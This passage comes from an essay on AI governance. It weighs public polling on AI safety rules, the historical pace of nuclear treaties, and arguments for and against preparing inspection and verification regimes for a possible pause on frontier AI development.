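After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only six months to write a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and bring it into force. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves didn't take effect until 1996. After a shock, governments seem to make commitments quickly when these require little of them, but more demanding ones still take years unless somebody has prepared them in advance.

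### Would voters support a treaty?

In polls, most Americans favour caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI faster even if that means fewer such rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

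Poll results depend on how the question is worded, though. In spring 2023, YouGov found that about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause, while the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% using different wording. All of these polls predate the events of 2026.

None of these questions mentions China, foreign inspectors or the benefits lost by giving up better AI. Someone who wants safety rules at home could easily oppose letting Chinese officials into American data centres. In a 2024 University of Maryland survey that came closer to asking about such an agreement, about three-quarters of respondents favoured an international agency to oversee large AI projects after reading arguments on both sides. But even strong support for a specific treaty may not be enough. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 even though about 80% of Americans wanted it approved.

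### Can preparation do harm?

Some supporters of a halt worry that preparation will replace action. Nate Soares of MIRI called the petition progress but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. Lifland and colleagues also want more than preparation, calling for an urgent pause or substantial pacing, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

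Mowshowitz replies that the petition would have lost many signatures if it had asked companies to stop. That is probably true, and a halt would need the same inspectors and chip records anyway. But a company can easily endorse preparation and carry on as before, so money and deadlines are better evidence of commitment than signatures. The small grants for verification research that Baker and colleagues counted suggest that preparation had barely begun.

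Opponents of restraint worry that preparation makes restrictions seem normal before anyone has justified them. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, would rather open up AI development than slow it. He says that if Anthropic wants a slowdown, the company with the best model could simply stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. But a competitor could soon use the model to overtake that company and would then have to make the same promise, so Howard's plan would also need an agreement.

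Others suspect commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before its June essay appeared. The commentary also describes the essay as a call to slow down or pause, although Favaro and Clark asked only for the ability to do so. Chinese officials may read the essay the same way.

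The worry about normalising restrictions is more serious for some preparations than for others. Research, draft treaties and trained inspectors do little harm if nobody ever uses them. A chip registry or a legal power to stop training can be used for other purposes, much as the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting what officials may do with the records, allowing court appeals, and making the powers expire after a few years if no agreement has taken effect.
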